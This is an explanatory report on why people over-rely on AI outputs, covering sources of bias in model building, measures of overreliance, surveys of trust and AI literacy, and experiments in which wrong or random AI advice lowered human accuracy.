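# Why people trust AI decisions without knowing how the model was built, and what happens when the model is biased

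## What overtrust is, and why bias raises its cost

Overtrust in artificial intelligence (AI) means trusting an AI model more than its performance on the case at hand warrants. An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from data and outputs a prediction, a recommendation or an answer. Judges see these outputs as risk scores, doctors see them as suggested diagnoses, and chatbot users see them as paragraphs of text. The output usually comes with no explanation of how developers built the model.

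Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject a model's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. Both are habits of users, whereas a biased model is one whose errors fall systematically on one group of people or one type of case. If a user accepts all of a biased model's output, its errors keep affecting the same people.

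### How developers build a predictive model

Suppose a developer building a model to predict for judges how likely a defendant is to offend again starts by gathering training data, the examples from which the model will learn, such as the files of past defendants in a few counties. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, identify the stages of this process at which harm can enter. At the data-gathering stage, they describe representation bias, in which the sample includes few or no people from part of the population and the model does worse on that part. A judge would want to know how many of the training files resemble the current defendant's. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, points out that even a perfect sample carries whatever inequities shaped the records.

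Each example also needs a label, the recorded outcome. Here the label would be whether the person offended again, which nobody observes directly. Police records miss unreported offences and include arrests of innocent people. It therefore helps to ask who or what produced the labels and whether they are equally reliable for every group.

The target is the quantity that the model learns to predict. With police records, it would have to be something like rearrest within two years, which stands in for crime. Suresh and Guttag give this substitution as an example, along with using "pain medication prescribed by doctor" to stand in for a patient's pain. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, they will arrest more of its residents for the same conduct, and a model can then predict arrests well even though it predicts crimes badly. A judge who reads "high risk" needs to know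 which outcome the model predicts.

In the next step, training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers until the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible, usually on average over all the examples. In an average, a group with 900 examples counts nine times as much as a group with 100. Suresh and Guttag add that a single model may work badly when it combines populations in which the same facts point to different outcomes. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022), which applies their scheme to software that identifies people by voice, also lists modelling choices that widen the gaps in performance between groups. A user would need to know which measure of success training used, and whether it included anything besides the overall average.

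Finally, the developer tests the model on labelled examples held back from training and reports the share it gets right as the headline accuracy. To judge a particular decision, a user needs the error rate on similar cases, which the headline figure doesn't give. The test examples may also differ from the cases that users bring. And because the test only compares predictions with labels, it can't reveal faults in the labels. For example, a model that predicts arrests correctly will score well even if arrests are a poor measure of crime.

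After release, people may use the model in ways the developer never tested. *ECHO* describes how tools that assist decisions commonly come to make them, and connects this change with overreliance.

A general chatbot complicates all of these steps. Its developer trains a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, then trains it further on ratings or graded tasks so that it gives useful answers. There is no single target like "rearrested within two years", and no one has tested the model on the user's exact question. Its test scores cover questions that someone else chose. The model may also give a different answer to the same question on another day, so one good answer is weaker evidence than it seems.

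### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire and reliance by observing behaviour. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard definition of trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Some philosophers object that only people can be trusted and that we merely rely on machines, as we rely on a chair. This objection matters less here because people readily answer questions about trusting AI. The practical difficulty is that their answers don't match their behaviour.

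Trust and reliance do not always go together. Everett and colleagues describe research in which people say they trust a system but then do not use it. They also describe a cross-cultural study in which participants trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust "neither necessary nor sufficient" for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. For example, an overworked official may follow a score despite distrusting it.

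In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a scale of trust and willingness to believe the system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice. The scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in following. A survey that finds high trust is therefore some evidence of reliance, but fairly weak evidence of overreliance, which also depends on whether the advice was wrong.

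### Measuring reliance

Overreliance means following a model's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. The corresponding rates are:

overreliance rate = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice

underreliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants with one form of AI assistance adopted the model's suggestion on 122 hard items 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% when it was wrong, so their underreliance rate was 23% and their overreliance rate was 61%. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice in about 38% to 40% of trials, so the overreliance rate was again around 60%.

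Other studies use a different denominator, which can change the figure greatly. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports over-reliance of only 1.7% and under-reliance of 3.9%. Its over-reliance figure is the percentage of cases in which the AI misled a team that had started with the right answer, out of all cases in which the team had started with the right answer. Most of those cases may have involved no wrong advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower definition, in which the user starts out right, the AI is wrong, and the user switches.

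An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. A user answers 1,000 two-answer questions alone and gets 800 right. The model is wrong on 100 of the questions, including 70 that the user first got right. After seeing the model's advice, the user switches to the wrong answer on 14 of those 70 and keeps the wrong answer on the other 30, where both were wrong from the start. The 14 switches are 1.75% of the 800 questions the user first got right, but 20% of the 70 on which the model was wrong. The overreliance rate as defined above is 44%, because the user's final answer matched the model's wrong advice on 44 of 100 questions.

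The 30 shared errors are hard to classify. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* notes, researchers can't infer reliance when the user's first answer already agrees with the AI's, since the user might have made the same mistake alone. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten counted such errors as over-reliance, ten left them out, and two used a third scheme. An advantage of the broader rate, which includes shared errors, is that researchers can calculate it even when users see the advice from the start and never record their own answer, as happens to many people at work.

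For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a flat rents for 1,000 euros a month, sees a model's estimate of 1,400 and settles on 1,100, the weight they gave the advice is 100 ÷ 400, or 0.25. A weight of zero means they ignored the advice, and one means they adopted it outright. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first guess. It also doesn't distinguish good advice from bad, so a weight near one might reflect overreliance or good sense.

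### From reliance to accuracy

Take a task with two possible answers, such as release or detain, and let *m* be the model's accuracy, the share of cases on which it is right. A final decision can come out right in two ways. Either the model was right and the user followed it, or the model was wrong and the user rejected its advice, which in a two-answer task means choosing the right answer. The first happens in a share of cases equal to *m* times the share of right advice that the user follows. The second happens in a share equal to (1 − *m*) times the share of wrong advice that the user rejects. Adding them gives:

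final accuracy = *m* × (share of right advice followed) + (1 − *m*) × (share of wrong advice rejected)

Schoeffer and colleagues derive an equivalent relation and work through a model that is right on seven cases out of ten. A user who follows seven of its ten recommendations can be 100% accurate, if those are the seven right ones, or only 40% accurate, if the user accepts all three wrong recommendations and overrides three right ones. If the user can't tell good advice from bad and follows 70% of each kind, their expected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, which is worse than the 70% they would get by following every recommendation. The paper proves more generally that a user who can't tell good advice from bad can never expect to beat the model, and does better the more often they follow it.

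Involving a person raises accuracy above *m* only if the person's correct overrides outnumber the mistaken ones. A model that is right 90% of the time gives nine pieces of right advice for every wrong one, so the user has to reject wrong advice at more than nine times the rate of right advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants rejected 39% of wrong suggestions and 23% of right ones, a ratio of 1.7. In a two-answer task with a 90% accurate model, those rates would yield a final accuracy of about 73%. This estimate may be too low, because the study's figures come from items on which the model was right only 46 times out of 122, and people may be better at telling right advice from wrong on easier material. However, with more than two possible answers, the formula overestimates accuracy, since rejecting a wrong answer does not supply the right one. Participants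 who rejected an incorrect suggestion in that study were right only 28.9% of the time.

People can lower their overreliance rate and still make worse decisions. Someone who follows a 90% accurate model on every case has an overreliance rate of 100% and gets 90% of cases right. Someone who rejects half of the model's wrong advice and a tenth of its right advice has an overreliance rate of 50% but gets only 86% right.

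### When deferring to a model is reasonable

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare a person's reliance on AI with what a rational person would do given the same information. They object to judging reliance only by whether the advice turned out right, because nobody knows that when making the decision. A rational person defers when the model is more likely than they are to be right on this case or, if some mistakes are worse than others, when deferring has the higher expected payoff. Someone who follows a model with a 95% chance of being right, when their own chance is 60%, has decided well even if the model turns out to be wrong.

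Overtrust has to be judged case by case. Guo and colleagues distinguish a baseline, in which a person always follows either their own judgment or the model, whichever is better on average, from a benchmark, in which a perfectly rational person picks the better of the two in each case. People can fall short of the benchmark by following the model too often or too seldom overall. They can also follow it about as often as they should, but in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call this second shortfall discrimination loss, and knowing the model's average accuracy doesn't reduce it.

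Philosophers debate a similar question about deferring to experts. According to the track-record argument, if a source reliably outperforms you, you do best to replace your own reasons with its verdict, because adding your less reliable judgement lowers accuracy. The result about users who can't discriminate is a quantitative version of this argument. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts much of it and makes deference the default towards a system with a well-established advantage, but names four conditions for withholding it: the case is outside the domain in which the system was validated, there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system probably did not take into account, such as something a patient mentioned that was not recorded.

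Users can often check that last condition themselves. The conditions about domain and bias are harder to check because they depend on facts from the building of the model: whose cases went into the data, what the labels recorded, and how the error rate varied between groups. Without those facts, a user can rely only on the default.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Two hypothetical models each judge the same 1,000 cases, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and each gets 900 right. The even model is wrong on 10% of each group. The lopsided model makes 50 errors in each group, which is about 6% of group A but half of group B. In this example, users follow 90% of the wrong advice from either model.

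| | Even model | Lopsided model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Errors in group A (900 cases) | 90 (10%) | 50 (5.6%) |
| Errors in group B (100 cases) | 10 (10%) | 50 (50%) |
| Wrong decisions in group A from following wrong advice | 81 | 45 |
| Wrong decisions in group B from following wrong advice | 9 | 45 |

Both models lead to 90 wrong decisions in total, but they distribute them differently between the groups. A member of group B has a 9% chance of a wrong decision under the even model and a 45% chance under the lopsided one. The 90% following rate is an assumption, but this fivefold difference doesn't depend on it. At the 61% rate that participants showed in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, group B would suffer about 6 wrong decisions with the even model and about 30 with the lopsided one.

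Bias makes overtrust a problem for accuracy as well as fairness. Suppose the user, deciding alone, is right 80% of the time in both groups. With the even model, the user should defer on every case, because the model is right 90% of the time in each group. With the lopsided model, deferring on every case still yields 900 right decisions. But that model is right only half the time in group B, so a user who deferred in group A and decided group B's cases alone would get 850 + 80 = 930 right. Deferring on every case therefore loses 30 correct decisions, all of them in group B.

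The remedy has to be selective, because a user who learns of the bias and abandons the lopsided model gets 800 right, a hundred fewer than by accepting everything. The gain of 30 depends on the user being better than the model in group B. If the user's own judgement there is also no better than chance, perhaps because the same records shaped it, deciding those cases without the model gains nothing.

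Users may not discover the problem through experience. The lopsided model makes an error in group B on 50 of the 1,000 cases, or 5%. Someone who sees ten cases drawn at random has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of seeing no such error, and a 35% chance of seeing nobody from group B at all. A user would need to see 59 cases to have a 95% chance of encountering even one group B error, and one error would not be enough to show a pattern. On average, the user would still see nine right answers out of ten, the same as with the even model.

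All of this assumes that the user finds out which advice was wrong. A judge who detains someone because of a high risk score never learns whether that person would have offended if released. Under Lange's rule, users stop deferring once there is evidence of bias, so this judge has no reason to stop until someone counts errors by group and finds bias.

### Weak spots behind high scores in current models

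This problem persists as models improve, because errors become rarer but high average scores still hide where they fall. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026), a Google benchmark, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and across the variants in a family.

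The failures were also concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning time helped a good deal on text and symbolic tasks but much less on visual ones. A person who has watched a model answer twenty text questions correctly has learned little about how it will handle a photograph.

These percentages are not everyday error rates, because the benchmark's makers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it. The tasks are easy for people, so a user who looks at the picture will usually catch the mistake. The risk is to users who rely on the model instead of looking, or who cannot see the picture.

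*HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, found a similar pattern with harder material. Accuracy on counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5% across models, even as overall accuracy rose. Before a late addition to the line-up, all eight models failed the same 461 of the 2,876 items on all three runs, so a second opinion from another of the eight would not have helped on those items. Elsewhere the models' weaknesses differed. For example, GPT-6 Astra trailed Qwen 3.8 Max on colour perception, and Qwen trailed Seed-Evolving on counting. Models with similar totals could be strong and weak in different areas, as the even and lopsided models were, and a user choosing by the total could not tell which weaknesses the chosen model had.

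## Surveys of what people know about AI and how they use its answers

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, conducted for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. Two thirds used AI tools at least every few months, but 61% had no AI training and 48% reported knowing little about AI. Even so, 55% agreed they could evaluate the accuracy of AI responses. Some of that confidence may come from the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how things work.

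### Trust and checking in 47 countries

To measure trust, the researchers asked, "How willing are you to trust AI?" They randomly assigned each person to answer about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in human resources, or AI in general. Overall, 46% were at least "somewhat willing", 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. Trust was higher for healthcare (52%) than for the other three (42% to 45%), and higher in emerging economies (57%) than in advanced ones (39%). The measure covers willingness to share data with a system as well as to rely on its output, so someone who believes a chatbot's answers but won't give it their medical records may not count as trusting.

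The survey's best-known figure, that two in three people rely on AI output without evaluating it, comes from a different question, which only employees answered. They were asked "At your work, how often have you…" about a list of items that included "Relied on AI output without evaluating the information". For this item, 34% answered never, 24% rarely, and 42% sometimes or more often. The 66% includes everyone who answered rarely or more often, so it groups people who skipped a check once with people who never check.

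None of these figures measures the rate of overreliance, because the answers don't show whether the unchecked output was wrong. In a closer measure, 56% said they had made mistakes in their work due to AI, including 31% who said this had happened sometimes or more often. But people can report only the mistakes they noticed, and those who never check the output will notice the fewest.

Reports of checking may also be inaccurate. Gillespie and colleagues warn that employees may under-report careless use, even in an anonymous survey, because it reflects badly on them. Employees may differ on what counts as checking. One might count a quick read-through as evaluating the output, while another would count only looking up the facts elsewhere.

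### Why people who distrust AI still accept its answers

Americans view AI more negatively than these trust figures might suggest. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys with random samples and found more negative than positive views in every one. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned. The wording of the question affects the size of the gap. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose. In a Quinnipiac poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm.

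Yet roughly one in four US adults use a chatbot every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that Gallup found a similar pattern across countries. People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. Use can grow even as trust falls. In 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43% in two years, while the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%.

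This is partly because the polls ask about AI's effect on society, and someone who fears that AI will destroy jobs has no particular reason to doubt a chatbot's answer about a tax form. Gillespie and colleagues found that 65% of people had faith in AI's ability to give accurate output and a helpful service, while 52% had faith in its safety and ethics. Americans are also less pessimistic about AI's effect on themselves than on society. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* reports a February 2026 survey in which 40% expected AI's effect on society to be negative and 16% positive, while 31% expected its effect on themselves to be negative and 23% positive.

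Convenience also affects how much people rely on AI. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more readily, because it was always available and they could make mistakes in private. They complained about its accuracy ("It's terrible at math") but still used it when they got stuck at two in the morning. Pressure at work may have a similar effect. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, employees under more strain reported more complacent use of AI, with a correlation of 0.31.

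People who distrust an AI system can also have good reason to accept each of its answers. Someone who thinks a chatbot gets one answer in five wrong may tell a pollster that they don't trust it. But if they would be wrong more often on their own and have no time to check, they still do best to accept every answer.

Distrust helps when it leads people to check an AI's answers. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, found that people who trusted the AI system more tended to use the underlying evidence less (a correlation of −0.29). One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Gillespie and colleagues found the same tendency among employees. In their statistical model of critical engagement, which covers habits such as verifying output before using it, trust had a coefficient of −0.24. AI literacy had a coefficient of 0.41, so employees who considered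 themselves knowledgeable about AI reported more of these habits.

### AI literacy and willingness to use AI

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in seven studies that people with lower AI literacy were generally more receptive to AI, meaning more inclined to use it. We would expect this if not knowing how models work makes people accept them. But when the researchers asked four groups for their predictions, between 64% and 74% of each group said that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

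The first study compared 27 countries. It measured literacy with an index of AI talent, which combines job titles, programming activity and coursework. It measured receptivity with a 2021 Ipsos poll that asked, for example, whether AI products make life easier. Average agreement ranged from 37% to 80%. Agreement was about 6 percentage points lower for each doubling of a country's talent score, or about 4 points lower after adjusting for the Human Development Index, which covers income, education and life expectancy. This is weak evidence about individuals, because the talent index largely reflects how many specialists a country has, whereas Ipsos polled the general public.

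The other six studies tested individuals. Tully and colleagues wrote a 25-question multiple-choice test from teaching materials on AI, with advice from data scientists and programmers. They also used the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT to write questions on 17 competencies from earlier academic work, and kept one question for each competency. The table shows five of the six studies. Its last column gives the share of the variation in receptivity that literacy scores account for, calculated from the paper's test statistics as t² ÷ (t² + degrees of freedom).

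| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | Change per extra correct answer | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments (1 to 5) | −0.05 | 5% |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Use of five types of AI tool in the past six months (1 to 5) | −0.09 | 8% |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks (1 to 7) | −0.10 | 10% |
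| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agreement with four general statements about AI (1 to 7) | −0.04 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks (1 to 7) | −0.05 | 4% |

Lower AI literacy is consistently linked to greater enthusiasm for AI, but the effects are small. In Study 4, which has the strongest link and a sample representative of the US population, people who answered five fewer of the 25 questions correctly were on average half a point keener on AI on the seven-point scale. Literacy explains at most 10% of the variation between individuals in every row.

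### The magic explanation

Tully and colleagues propose that people who know less about AI find it magical. Someone who knows about pattern matching can see how a program might predict how funny a joke is without having a sense of humour. Someone who doesn't is more likely to feel awe, which makes AI attractive. In Study 4, people with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". Study 5 also measured awe, which was higher among people with lower scores.

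Perceptions of magic probably explain only part of the link. In Study 4, each extra correct answer was associated with a 0.10 drop in receptivity. These perceptions accounted for an estimated 0.01 to 0.03 of that drop, or about a tenth to a third of it.

Comparing tasks gives better support for the magic explanation. If magic is the cause, the link should weaken on tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. In Study 6, it was weaker on tasks that people considered more objective. In Study 7, Tully and colleagues randomly assigned 1,006 people to one of two sets of ten tasks from the same fields. In journalism, for example, one set included writing an opinionated editorial and the other included checking facts and sources. On the tasks that seemed to need human qualities, preference for AI fell by 0.12 points with each extra correct answer. On the other tasks, it rose by 0.08 points.

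This reversal limits what the finding can explain about AI decisions. Scoring a defendant's risk looks more like doing a calculation than writing a joke. If judges see it that way, Study 7 suggests that the judges who know least about AI would be the least keen on AI risk scores.

In Study 5, people with lower AI literacy scores rated AI as less capable at tasks such as driving a car or writing a news article, so overestimating what AI can do doesn't seem to explain their greater receptivity to it. They also feared its effect on humanity more. Both views should make them less receptive to AI, and when Tully and colleagues adjusted for them, the link between low literacy and receptivity grew stronger.

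People with low scores wanted AI to do more tasks even though they thought it less capable, so their receptivity doesn't imply that they think its answers are accurate. That makes it harder to treat receptivity as a sign of overreliance. None of the seven studies measured whether participants followed wrong advice. Study 2 came closest, because the highest option on its scale was handing in the chatbot's text as written and the next highest was checking the facts first. But students with lower scores were also more likely to use the chatbot at all, which includes using it only for ideas.

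### Evidence that complicates the link

*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the data from Study 3 and reproduced the overall link, then separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other four types of tool, which included image generators and health apps. For those four, people who scored one standard deviation higher on literacy had about one-third lower odds of ever having used a tool. For writing assistants, the analysis found no clear link between literacy and either trying them or using them often. When Inouzhe Valdes used Tully and colleagues' control variables instead, literacy was linked to how often people used writing assistants. The result for chatbots therefore depends on the choice of controls and does not show that there is no link. Chatbots matter most here because 73% of employees who use AI at work use general-purpose tools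 of this kind.

Careless answering could produce a similar pattern. Someone who clicks at random will score badly on a literacy test and also report using tools that most people have never tried. In Study 3, the share of participants who had never used a given type of tool ranged from 65% to 78% across the four less common types. Tully and colleagues screened participants with attention checks, which reduces this problem, but a person can pass a simple check and still rush through a 17-question test.

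Gillespie and colleagues found that people who reported more knowledge of AI, more skill with it or more training trusted it more at work, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.45. Tully and colleagues measured AI literacy by how many questions people answered correctly, not by how much they thought they knew, which may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other. A confident user with a poor grasp of AI would report knowing a lot but score low on a test.

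Comparisons between countries are also hard to reconcile. Gillespie and colleagues found more trust in emerging economies, which fits the first study by Tully and colleagues if those countries have less AI talent. But people there said they knew more about AI, and were more likely to know that social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition use it (70% versus 61%). This last measure is a weak test of knowledge because the right answer was yes for all three technologies, so anyone inclined to say yes would have scored well.

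Training doesn't clearly go with more careful use either. Employees with AI training were more likely than those without it to say they regularly engaged critically with AI (53% against 40%), but they also reported more complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%). The latter difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. Complacent or inappropriate use here includes breaking company rules and hiding AI use, as well as failing to check AI's answers. Trained employees may also check carefully on some tasks and not at all on others.

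These links are all correlations, so they can't show that ignorance causes acceptance. In Study 3, AI literacy scores correlated at 0.51 with general knowledge, and people with more general knowledge used AI less. The link between AI literacy and AI use remained after adjustment for general knowledge and several other traits, but an unmeasured trait could still affect both. Causation could also run the other way if people who dislike AI read more about it. Tully and colleagues measured literacy instead of trying to change it because teaching people about AI takes time and motivation. An experiment that taught AI literacy would still need to include wrong advice to test whether knowledge reduces overreliance, as one with physicians trained in AI literacy did.

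## Experiments in which the AI's advice is wrong or random

Researchers can measure overreliance by deciding in advance which of an AI's answers will be wrong, then counting how often people follow them. Psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used this method in 1999, when they gave students a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention, and the researchers made the aid fail a few times. When it gave no alert, students with the aid missed events that students without it usually caught. When it gave a wrong instruction, many followed it even though the gauges contradicted it. Psychologists call both mistakes automation bias. Recent experiments mostly study the second, because AI models now offer explicit answers to adopt or reject.

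### Random advice in simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to imagine that they were operating an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot was introduced as programmed for such images but fallible. It actually processed no images, and it disagreed with half of the first answers regardless of whether they were right.

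When the robot disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 58.3% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67.3% of the time in an online experiment with 423. *Study Shows People Place Too Much Trust in AI*, a university press release by Murray, describes this as about two-thirds of people changing their minds. But the figures are percentages of disagreements, so they don't show how many people switched often or rarely.

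Switching made participants much less accurate. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time in the laboratory and 65.0% online. After the robot disagreed, these figures fell to 53.8% and 41.3%, so the online participants did worse than chance. Participants showed some judgement, since they were more likely to switch when their first answer was wrong. They were also less likely to abandon a first answer of "ally" than one of "enemy", which suggests that they resisted advice to kill more than advice to hold fire. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants switched in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid robot and 65.1% of those with a machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

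Holbrook and colleagues argue that people might have been expected to disregard a robot that admitted it was fallible and then disagreed with them half the time, but that may be too much to expect. Suppose a robot was right nine times out of ten and its mistakes were unrelated to the participant's. It would still have disagreed with someone who was right 72% of the time in about four rounds out of 12, compared with six for the random robot. Two extra disagreements gave participants little warning, and nobody learned during the task whether any answer was correct.

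Participants also doubted their own memory. In the laboratory, those who switched had rated their confidence in their first answer at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, which gave them a reason to switch. Their mistake was to assume the robot was competent when their only evidence was its own introduction. A general warning that it could be wrong didn't help them identify which answers were wrong.

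### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Participants in the drone task received advice whether they wanted it or not, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people choose whether to consult an AI. They used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

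A chatbot running GPT-4o appeared beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale. In the first study, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 worked without it. People with the chatbot opened it for a little over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

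Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. But the 79.8% overstates how much harm the chatbot did, because people often reach the same wrong answers by themselves. Participants without the chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. Accuracy was 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Access to a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, although people opened it for only 53% of those puzzles. If it had no effect on the rest, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where people consulted it.

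The table shows the three main studies. The last two columns count only puzzles for which the participant opened the chatbot. The second study had 485 participants, some of whom had 30 seconds per puzzle. The third had 450 participants. Some of them received 20 cents for each correct answer, with entry into a $20 lottery, and feedback after each puzzle on whether they were right.

| Condition | Correct without AI | Correct with AI available | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
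|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | about 51% | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 38.9% | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% | 92.2% | 57.7% |

A chatbot that was wrong about half the time raised average accuracy in every condition but the last. (The 51% for Study 1 is the average of its results with right and wrong advice.) When people get more than half of the puzzles wrong on their own, bad advice lowers their accuracy less than good advice raises it. In the last condition, bonuses and feedback had raised the accuracy of people working without the chatbot to 64%, and the chatbot no longer improved the average.

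Participants were poor at telling right advice from wrong. In the conditions without a time limit, bonus or feedback, they followed right advice only 6 to 13 percentage points more often than wrong advice. In Study 1, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, against 65% for those without it, and those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

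People who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI were more likely to follow the AI's wrong answers. In Study 1, the odds of following them were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. People who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the wrong answers.

Time pressure did not make people accept more wrong advice, but it made those who rejected it less likely to reach the right answer. When Shaw and Nave pooled the studies, only about three in ten rejections of wrong advice under time pressure led to the right answer rather than another wrong one, compared with roughly three in four otherwise. A reviewer with half a minute per case may notice a problem with the advice but not have time to work out the right answer.

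These puzzles were an unusual test because a chatbot can normally solve them. Participants who had seen one do well on similar questions had some reason to accept its answers, and Shaw and Nave acknowledge that surrender can be the best policy when the system is better than the person. In an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw called the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI.

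### Money and feedback

The bonus and feedback in Study 3 more than doubled the share of wrong advice that people rejected, from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed slightly more of the right advice, so they can get better at telling the two apart. But even with the bonus and feedback, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points, from 64.2% without the chatbot to 45.5%. Without them, it lowered accuracy by 12 points. The difference between these losses may be due to chance, since each participant solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, but there is no sign that the bonus and feedback made wrong advice less harmful.

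Shaw and Nave introduced the bonus and the feedback together, so their study doesn't show which one helped. Two other sets of experiments tested them separately on different tasks.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions so that the model they used would answer wrongly. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first study, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time.

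In a later study, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. These stakes helped somewhat, but access to the AI still cut the share of correct answers from 33% to 17%, compared with a drop from 28% to 10% without stakes. Participants with money at stake also asked for advice a little less often, 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4. People with AI access were much more confident, averaging 76 out of 100 without stakes, compared with 30 for people who had no AI.

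The option to decline matters because people at work can often ask for more information or pass a case on. Experiments that force people to choose between two answers can't show whether AI advice discourages this. In the last study by Marcoccia and colleagues, the advice appeared on the screen unrequested, and the share of declined questions still fell from 35% to 1% when there were no stakes. The accuracy losses are weak evidence about AI models in general, since the researchers picked the questions to produce errors, and newer models correctly answered most of the questions the researchers checked.

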